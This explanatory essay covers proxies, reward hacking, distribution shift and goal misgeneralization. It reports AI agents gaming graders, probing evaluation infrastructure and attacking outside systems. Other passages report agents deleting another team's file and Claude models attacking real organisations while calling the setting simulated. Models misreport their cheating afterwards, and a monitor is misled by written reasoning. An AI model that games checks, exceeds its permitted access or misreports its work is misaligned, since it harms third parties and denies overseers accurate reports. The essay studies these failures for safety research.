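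The number of chronic conditions a patient has is still a proxy. When a scheme has limited places, they should go to the people who would benefit most, who may not be the sickest. Medical records also show only diagnosed conditions, so patients who struggle to see a doctor may look healthier than they are. If this is more common among Black patients, even the corrected ranking would understate their need.

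### When approval became part of the target

Developers often finish training chat models with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated responses more likely. With several signals, the total reward is roughly w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is a rating and each w is its weight. Adding a new signal therefore reduces the relative influence of the old ones, even if nobody changes them.

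In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

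The new signal, based on user ratings, was sensible to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But users also tend to favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

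OpenAI's written guidelines for the model already discouraged sycophancy, so the company had described what it wanted correctly but trained for something slightly different. Its checks before release did not catch the difference. The automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But the trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which also mostly measure approval. The trial probably had the same flaw as the training, much as Ariane 5's backup unit had the same software fault as the unit it backed up.

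Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because its metrics were good. It later called this the wrong decision, began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and said it would block a launch over such problems even when the metrics looked fine.

### Agents that cheat on their tasks

AI agents are models that carry out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code. Developers often grade an agent's work with automatic tests, using a pass as a proxy for doing the job. *Progress Report* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an agent whose code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. This can happen without any cheating, because tests check only some of what a reviewer cares about.

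METR also found cheating. It used automated monitors to read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write while working, and catalogued cases of reward hacking. It concluded that the models knew users would not want this behaviour and did it anyway.

A year later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had checked tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks. In these tasks, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within set rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not part of the exercise, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. One task was impossible because the institute had misconfigured it. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own infrastructure,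 which set off a security alert.

The institute's systems were secure enough to prevent any damage, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, fared worse. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity benchmark's offline environment and attacked the company. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

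In research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously, according to both Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). If this holds generally, a loophole in a training task is worse than the same loophole in a test, because training rewards the model for using it.

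### Cheating rates in December 2026

The broadest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched at the start of December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated in each scenario, then averages these shares across scenarios.

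OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8 per cent of runs, followed by its GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1 per cent. Faisal reports rates of 4.1 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0 to 19.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 models, and 16.6 to 44.1 per cent for four models with downloadable weights. The highest rates were 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the exact order of the models with the lowest rates means little, but sampling error cannot explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates.

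An average like this doesn't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model would score 4 per cent if it cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The first pattern would be fairly easy to work around, but the second would cause trouble in every scenario.

Gray Swan also counts behavior that doesn't involve tricking a scorer. In one scenario, it asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files, and the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

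Rates from tests are a poor guide to how often people run into reward hacking at work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and classes 217 (6 per cent) as reward hacking, while 43 per cent concern overeagerness. Nobody has verified the reports, an AI classifier sorted them, and users can only complain about cheating they notice.

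### A wrong objective, a faulty grader or a knowing violation

When an agent scores well without doing what people wanted, there are at least three possible explanations. The developers may have written down the wrong objective. The objective may have been right, but the grader had a loophole. Or the model may have been able to identify what people wanted but done something else. (A system can also learn a wrong goal from a good reward, which is a generalisation problem.) Each explanation requires a different fix, so knowing which one applies is useful.

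The best evidence that an objective is wrong comes from changing it and keeping everything else the same. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new predictors on the same patients with a different target, and the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group nearly doubled. The boat race is an even simpler case. The agent's only goal was the score, so failing to finish did not violate its instructions.

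Grading the same work again by stricter means can reveal a loophole in a grader. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. The US government's CAISI, which tests AI models, distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds a ready-made answer, and in grader gaming, it satisfies the check without solving the problem.

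Audits depend on a person or another AI model recognising the cheat, and either can miss it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting loopholes in a set of coding tasks. Because the researchers know where each loophole is, a program can record whether the agent used it.

Neither method shows what the model understood. A model can exploit a loophole in the grader knowingly or by mistake. One way to tell the difference is to state the rule and see whether the cheating stops. Kouremetis first told the models to solve the tasks legitimately and not to search the internet for solutions, then used a stricter prompt that listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 per cent with no such instruction to 8.5 per cent with the strict prompt. Some of the original cheating may therefore have come from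 models that thought web searches were allowed. That explanation does not fit the eight models that still passed tasks by cheating under the strict prompt.

Four models cheated more often after a warning, but a few extra cheats could be luck. The study ran each combination of model, task and prompt once, for 1,518 runs in total, so each model had only 23 runs per prompt.

The model's written reasoning is sometimes more direct evidence. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway, but models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. METR had found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice that it had used the clue. The two results are compatible because looking up an answer takes so little thought that a model need not write any of it down. A chain of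 thought can therefore show that a model knew what it was doing, but a monitor cannot rule out cheating just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

Asking the model afterwards is even less useful. The models AISI tested did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed, and AISI accepts that some may have misunderstood the rules.

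The wording of a task can also make it hard to tell whether an agent is following a bad objective or knowingly breaking the rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of them cheated in the first round. An agent could fairly read that instruction as making the tests the objective. That defence is harder to make for another result, in which most agents copied a teammate's cheat that was labelled "rejected".

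### What has brought the rates down

Clear instructions reduce cheating, but in the tests by Kouremetis, the cheating that remained shifted away from web searches and towards probing the evaluation's infrastructure. A list of forbidden actions covers only what its author thought of, so Efroni also tests prompts against exploits they do not anticipate.

AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and took this as a sign that the details of training largely determine the rate. Later figures fit that view. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* compared five models from 2024 and 2025 and found that OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. By December 2026, OpenAI's models had the four lowest rates in Gray Swan's test. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent for Opus 5.5.

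These comparisons between products do not show which change in training made the difference. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so developers cannot train on them, but a measured rate can also fall because models get better at hiding what they do. AISI treats its own figures as a lower bound, partly because its monitor may miss some attempts.

When agents work in teams, rejecting one agent's cheat does not always stop the others from cheating. In the experiments by Vaid, agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. On a new problem with nothing to copy, 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. A team that rejects a bad submission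 should therefore probably delete it from the shared record before other agents read it.

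## Why does a system that was right in testing go wrong in use?

Developers usually train a system on most of a large set of examples and hold back the rest for testing. The score on the held-back examples predicts later performance well only if later cases resemble them. Ariane 5's alignment software had worked well on Ariane 4, but that was weak evidence that it would work on a rocket with a different trajectory.

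A case is an input x with its correct answer y. Let P be the probability distribution that cases come from in training and testing, and let Q be the distribution they come from in use. Distribution shift means that P and Q differ. If h(x) is the system's answer to x, the error rate ε_P(h) is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a case from P, and ε_Q(h) is the same probability for a case from Q. Testing estimates ε_P(h), but the error rate users experience is ε_Q(h).

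Suppose a program that looks for fractures in X-rays is right on every image from a hospital's fixed scanner but on only half of those from a portable one. If 90 per cent of the test images come from the fixed scanner, its accuracy in testing is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95 per cent. The hospital then uses it on a ward where most patients are too ill to move, so 90 per cent of the images come from the portable scanner. The program would still give any image the same answer as before, but its accuracy is now 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 per cent.

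### How bad can it get?

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved an upper limit on the error in use for systems that choose between two answers:

ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½d(P, Q) + λ

The first term on the right is the error in testing. The second, ½d, measures how far apart the two sets of inputs are. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of programs that training could have produced, between how often the two programs disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. The third term, λ, is the lowest total error, ε_P(h*) + ε_Q(h*), that any single one of these programs, h*, can achieve.

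The proof compares h with h*. If h is wrong about a case from Q, then either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so ε_Q(h) is at most ε_Q(h*) plus the rate at which they disagree under Q. That rate is at most ½d higher than the rate at which they disagree under P. They disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, which under P happens at most ε_P(h) + ε_P(h*) of the time. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

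In the X-ray example, two programs that differ only on portable images disagree on 10 per cent of cases under P and 90 per cent under Q, so ½d is 0.8. If some other program could read every image correctly, λ is zero, and the bound allows an error of up to 0.05 + 0.8 = 0.85, or 85 per cent. The actual error is 45 per cent. The bound is often this loose, so it is more useful for identifying sources of error than for predicting the error rate. Developers can estimate d from inputs alone, but to estimate λ they need correct answers from the new setting, which they usually don't have before deployment. If the inputs stay the same and the correct answers change, d is zero and the change affects only λ.

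### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, built a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic developed it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

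Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores of Epic's sepsis model against the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The model raised alerts in 18 per cent of hospitalisations but missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

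The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy mainly to a difference in definitions, though distribution shift may also have contributed, since the hospital was new to the model and the patients came years later. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and discarded scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Much of the drop could therefore have occurred with identical patients, because the correct answers had changed. The billing codes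 were also a proxy, like the medical costs that stood in for medical need.

The mix of patients matters too. In later research described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the same model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across outside evaluations.

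Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can retrain on their own past patients, which brings P closer to Q. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had retrained it. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from local data, because all four systems used local data and Epic had also changed the type of model.

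Even the new version needs adjustment to work well at different sites. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one site had to set its alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while another could set it at 37. Between 74 and 87 per cent of the patients flagged at those settings did not develop sepsis. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 healthcare organisations using the new version and more than 100 still using the original.

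A second evaluation helps separate the effect of the sepsis definition from the effect of the patient group. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, recorded the new version's scores for 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham without showing them to clinicians. The same scores had AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under three standard definitions of sepsis. Under one definition, the AUC for predicting sepsis eight hours ahead was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Both effects are large enough to matter to a hospital choosing a model from a published score.

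### Models that only look the same

Local testing helps, but many different models can get the same score on the same test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce models that do equally well on held-back data but behave differently in use.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, a number that sets the network's starting weights, among other things. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied far more on pixelated ones. In another experiment, models that graded eye scans for diabetic eye disease performed alike on the usual test but differed on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. None of these models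 had an execution error, and a buyer could not have used the standard score to choose between them.

The d term in the bound measures this. If two classifiers agree under P but often disagree under Q, d is large, and choosing between them by test score amounts to choosing at random. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a model under particular conditions it is likely to meet. A stress test can cover only conditions someone has thought of, so it would have helped with the portable scanner only if the hospital had known about the ward.

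### The coin at the end of the level

Training can also leave the goal underspecified. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. Each level has a new computer-generated layout, but in training the coin was always at the far right. The agent earned its reward by getting the coin, exactly as the researchers wanted it to do.

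The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going to the far right had always earned the same reward, so nothing had favoured getting the coin over going right. When they placed the coin at random positions in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

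In another game, an agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. In the test they were plentiful, and the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

These failures differ from the boat race, where the score itself was a poor measure, and from an ordinary loss of skill. An agent that forgot how to jump would fall into the first pit, whereas this one competently did the wrong thing. It is less certain that "goal" is the right word for what it had learned, since the agent may instead have had a false assumption about where coins are. But an agent whose goal was the coin, and which only assumed the coin would be on the right, should have stopped when it came across one earlier, unless it had never learned to detect coins.

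Language models can also generalise in unwanted ways, although in the clearest experiments the training examples were themselves flawed. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of unrelated questions. Training on the same flawed code had no such effect when the user in the examples requested it for a security class. The model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as its coding.

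Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a similar comparison, made in the company's simplified simulation of the July attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight production models tested carried out the attack, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38 per cent of runs.

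### What a robust system has to know

A system can cope with changed conditions more easily if it represents cause and effect. An order for antibiotics is a good sign of sepsis because clinicians order them when they suspect infection. If a hospital starts giving antibiotics to every surgical patient as a precaution, orders will rise without an increase in sepsis, and a model that relies only on the correlation will raise false alarms. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, so it can predict what happens when something outside the system changes one of them.

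Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that a sufficiently robust agent must have causal knowledge of its environment. Their agent observes some facts and makes a decision, and a utility function scores the result. They consider shifts that change a variable by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as fixing its value or adding a constant, and random mixtures of these changes. Anyone who knows the agent's best decisions under all these shifts can reconstruct the causal links and probabilities among all the variables that affect the utility.

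An observer reconstructs the model by finding the points where the decision changes. Suppose a shift puts a patient in condition A with probability q and in condition B otherwise. Treatment gains a units of utility in A and loses b in B. Treating is better when qa > (1 − q)b, so a doctor who always decides well will switch to treating when q passes b/(a + b). If the doctor switches at q = 0.25, a must be three times b. With enough of these points, the observer can work out the rest of the model.

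Real agents are not optimal, so a second theorem allows each decision rule a regret of up to δ, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable expected utility. The reconstructed causal model is then approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may omit weak causal links. Conversely, by a third theorem, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

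The result depends on demanding assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the utility by changing the environment. This is true of diagnosis but not of driving, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks like driving. The best decision must also depend on the conditions, and the result excludes a few finely balanced environments. The most demanding assumption is that the agent can handle shifts in every relevant variable, which no sepsis model comes close to doing. A system that handles only a few kinds of shift may need only useful correlations.

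The theorems also limit what a developer can learn from more data. Observations from P alone usually cannot show whether X causes Y or Y causes X, because both can produce the same correlation. Ten times as many records from the same three hospitals would not fix this, so a developer who wants the strong kind of robustness needs data from changed conditions or a further assumption about the causes.

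### Many tasks in one world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extended the approach to agents whose actions do change their surroundings. This time the environment stays the same and the goals vary. A goal may consist of up to n steps that the agent must complete in order. For every such goal, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the probability of the best possible agent. Its choices then reveal the probability p that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The estimate p̂ satisfies

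|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals and observe which option it pursues, since a competent agent will choose the more likely one. If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps.

The proof by Richens and colleagues assumes a finite, fully observable environment whose rules do not change and in which every state can be reached from every other. It excludes agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues showed that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing how likely each action is to lead to each state. In a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their method recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

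Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent can therefore do well on many tasks and still lack the knowledge it would need if conditions changed. The bound on an agent's error is also loose for rare events, so an imperfect agent may have a badly wrong estimate of something that almost never happens, such as an unusual road condition that stops a robotaxi.

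### Taking the real world for a test

Tests of advanced AI models have an added difficulty, because a model may notice that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that this has become more common, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results show only how it behaves in tests.

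In 2026 four Claude models made the opposite mistake. Anthropic was running cybersecurity exercises like AISI's, with a fictional company as the target. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Across seven runs, the models acted against the systems of real organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), its first account of the incidents, attributed the models' attacks on real targets to a belief that the targets were part of the exercise. That would be a world-model error, caused largely by people giving the models false information. In September, Anthropic revised this diagnosis. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation, and that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from what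 they wrote.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run, without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified evidence as real at about 1 per cent of its steps, described it as simulated at 72 per cent and did not address the question at the rest. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the model's bias towards treating real evidence as simulated, because the separate copies had to answer a direct question and had not read the false instructions.

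It was reasonable to discount the evidence somewhat. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99 per cent probability to being in a simulation, and each observation is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Five independent observations would multiply the odds of the real internet by 3⁵ = 243, from 1:99 to 243:99, making it more likely than a simulation. The observations were not fully independent, since a very good replica would explain them all. But Mythos 5 never ran a systematic check in more than 1,800 actions.

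A false belief also does not fully explain the model's actions. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it acted against targets outside the exercise just as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that the system was live, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of those replays. The network's internal activity suggested that the model had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic considers this evidence weak.

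The case of an unreleased research model is closer to a real mistake about the world. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and found some misleading signs that it wasn't, including replies that seemed to arrive too quickly. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica, although it counted 31 per cent of the evidence as pointing to a real system. A separate copy counted 66 per cent. The model stopped when it later recognised the name of a real company. That may have been luck, because it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point. When Anthropic inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the target was real, it stopped every time.

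Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company, but it wrongly assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. The target had nearly the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. More evidence that the target was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate at which the model acted against it from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero. An early version of Opus 4.6 also assumed that everything it found belonged to the exercise. It had first tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work.

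These experiments distinguish the cases but do not give a percentage for each cause. For Opus 4.7, the main error was an unchecked belief about permission. The research model had a false picture of the world, partly because it interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured carrying on. Mythos 5 got its false picture from its instructions, kept it by discounting evidence, and was willing to proceed even when it admitted some doubt. That willingness is closer to an error in the objective, because it put finishing the task ahead of avoiding harm.

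Training may have contributed. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be correct during training, much as a CoinRun agent that moves right will usually find the coin. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying the setting was not real. But Anthropic found no single root cause, and such behaviour became less common as training went on. Adding more environments that reward a model for respecting limits lowered its average score for biased reasoning from 4.1 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale, where 1 is best.

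The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which was itself an AI model. The monitor flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it saw them without the reasoning, but only about 1 per cent when it read both, because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the exercise to test newer models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right in this test, so the results cannot show how often they would mistake a real system for a simulation.

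## If the objective or model is wrong, does better computation help or hurt?

Better computation makes a system more likely to carry out its plan. This helps people if the plan is roughly what they want, and hurts them if the plan is worse than what the system's mistakes would have produced. Separating the harm caused by the world model, the objective and the execution helps show which case applies.

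### Splitting the loss

Let U be the value people put on each possible outcome, and P the true probability of each outcome given an action. The system has its own versions of both, an objective Û and a world model P̂, and it chooses the action with the highest expected Û under P̂. The true value of an action a, V(a), is its expected U under P.

Now compare four actions. The best one by the true standard is a₁. Someone with the right objective but the system's world model would choose a₂. The system, with its own objective and its own model, chooses a₃, and a₄ is what it actually carries out. The total loss is then

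V(a₁) − V(a₄) = [V(a₁) − V(a₂)] + [V(a₂) − V(a₃)] + [V(a₃) − V(a₄)]

The brackets contain the losses from the world model, the objective and the execution. The loss from the world model cannot be negative, because no action is better than a₁. The other two can be negative, so a wrong objective or an execution error sometimes improves the outcome.

Suppose the thermostat with its sensor in the sun reads 3 degrees too high. The owner wants the room at 20 degrees, and each degree away from that adds one point of loss. When the thermostat is correctly set to 20, it keeps the room at 17, so the false reading causes a loss of 3 points. If the owner sets it to 23 by mistake, the room settles at 20. The wrong setting contributes a loss of −3, which brings the total loss to zero.

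The split also depends on which error is added first. With an accurate sensor and the wrong setting, the room would be at 23 degrees, so the objective accounts for 3 points of loss. Adding the false reading brings the room back to 20, so the world model accounts for −3. Adding the errors in the reverse order swaps these values, and both calculations are correct. Averaging them assigns each error a loss of zero, which is no more helpful, because moving the sensor into the shade without correcting the setting would make the room too hot.

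### When fewer mistakes do more harm

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns rewards for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. Outages become less frequent, but a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely.

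Suppose the agent can repair old power lines, pay customers to use less electricity at peak times, or loosen the thresholds. In this invented example, the true values of these actions are 10, 6 and −20, but the agent scores them at 7, 8 and 12. It takes its top-scored action with probability r, a simple measure of its reliability, and otherwise picks at random among all three.

A random pick has an average true value of (10 + 6 − 20)/3 = −1.33, so the expected true value is −20r − 1.33(1 − r). Raising reliability r from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers this expected value from −10.67 to −19.81. If the scores matched the true values, the agent would aim to repair the lines, and the same increase in r would raise the expected value from 4.33 to 9.89.

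In general, if the chosen action has true value v and the system's mistakes have an average true value of e, the expected value at reliability r is rv + (1 − r)e, which changes with r at the rate v − e. Greater reliability therefore helps when the chosen action is better than the average mistake and hurts when it is worse, whether or not the objective is right. If loosening the thresholds had scored 7.5 instead of 12, the agent would have chosen to pay customers. That is still not the best action, but greater reliability would have raised the expected value from 2.33 to 5.93.

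In most machines v is far above e, because a random movement of a rudder or a random dose of a drug is likely to be much worse than the planned one. The exceptions occur when the plan is unusually bad. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, for example, the crew kept control by stopping the aircraft from carrying out MCAS's commands.

Making a system less reliable is still a poor remedy for a bad objective. Even a grid agent that always picks at random has an expected value of −1.33. Correcting the objective adds 30r points, where r is the agent's reliability. A more reliable agent therefore gains more from the correction, with 15 points added when r is 0.5 and 29.7 when r is 0.99.

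Computation can improve by searching more widely as well as by making fewer mistakes. A grid agent whose search never reached the thresholds would have aimed to pay customers, for a value of 6, so finding one more option lowered the value by 26 points. Most research on this problem concerns how hard a system can search using a proxy before the results get worse. Researchers often discuss it as Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Under this law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

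### Why the top score disappoints

If a score equals the true value plus some random error, the option with the highest score probably has an error in its favour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the size of the disappointment. Let the true value X and the error Z be independent and normally distributed, both with a mean of zero. Among options with a score of s, the average true value is

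E[X | score = s] = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the true values and the scoring errors have equal variance, an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, the chosen option is worth less on average than its score, but searching for a higher score still gives a better result. Random error of this kind therefore cannot explain why optimisation sometimes does harm.

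Larger errors can make the search useless. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what happens when only options that score above a threshold are accepted and the error in the score is independent of the true value. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the accepted options ends up no higher than that of all options as the threshold rises. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows, though the theorem needs a slightly stricter definition. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without bound.

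The reason is that a very high score has different likely causes in the two cases. Suppose true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. If errors have the same distribution, the most likely way to reach a score of 10 is a value of 5 and an error of 5. If instead the likelihood of a large error of size x falls only as 1/x², an error of 10 is a hundredth as likely as an error of 1. A value of 5 is about 270,000 times less likely than a value of 0, so nearly every score of 10 comes from an option with an ordinary value and a huge error.

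Developers who train a chat model on a reward usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible outputs, where p is an output's probability under the new model and q is its probability under the original. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can fail if the reward is heavy-tailed. For any constant c, the new model can give outputs with rewards above t a total probability of only c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average reward however large t is, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. The model can therefore earn a very high reward while remaining almost unchanged and no more useful than before.

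Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, networks trained to predict which of two responses a person will prefer. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring strings found only very improbable ones, and a model that produced the best of them 1 per cent of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of average reward, despite a large divergence. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the guarantee for light tails also requires errors to be independent of quality, which the researchers think is probably false in practice. A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward.

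### What the objective leaves out

A proxy can also measure some things exactly and leave others out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. People always prefer more of each attribute, but resources are limited. The paper proves that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could reduce an omitted attribute a little further and gain a little more of one that its objective includes.

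Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, that revenue and engagement start at 1, and that diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. An optimiser that maximises only revenue plus engagement may raise those two equally while lowering the other two equally. When all four reach 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. But revenue and engagement can still rise, so the optimiser continues until they are at 7.07 and the others are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

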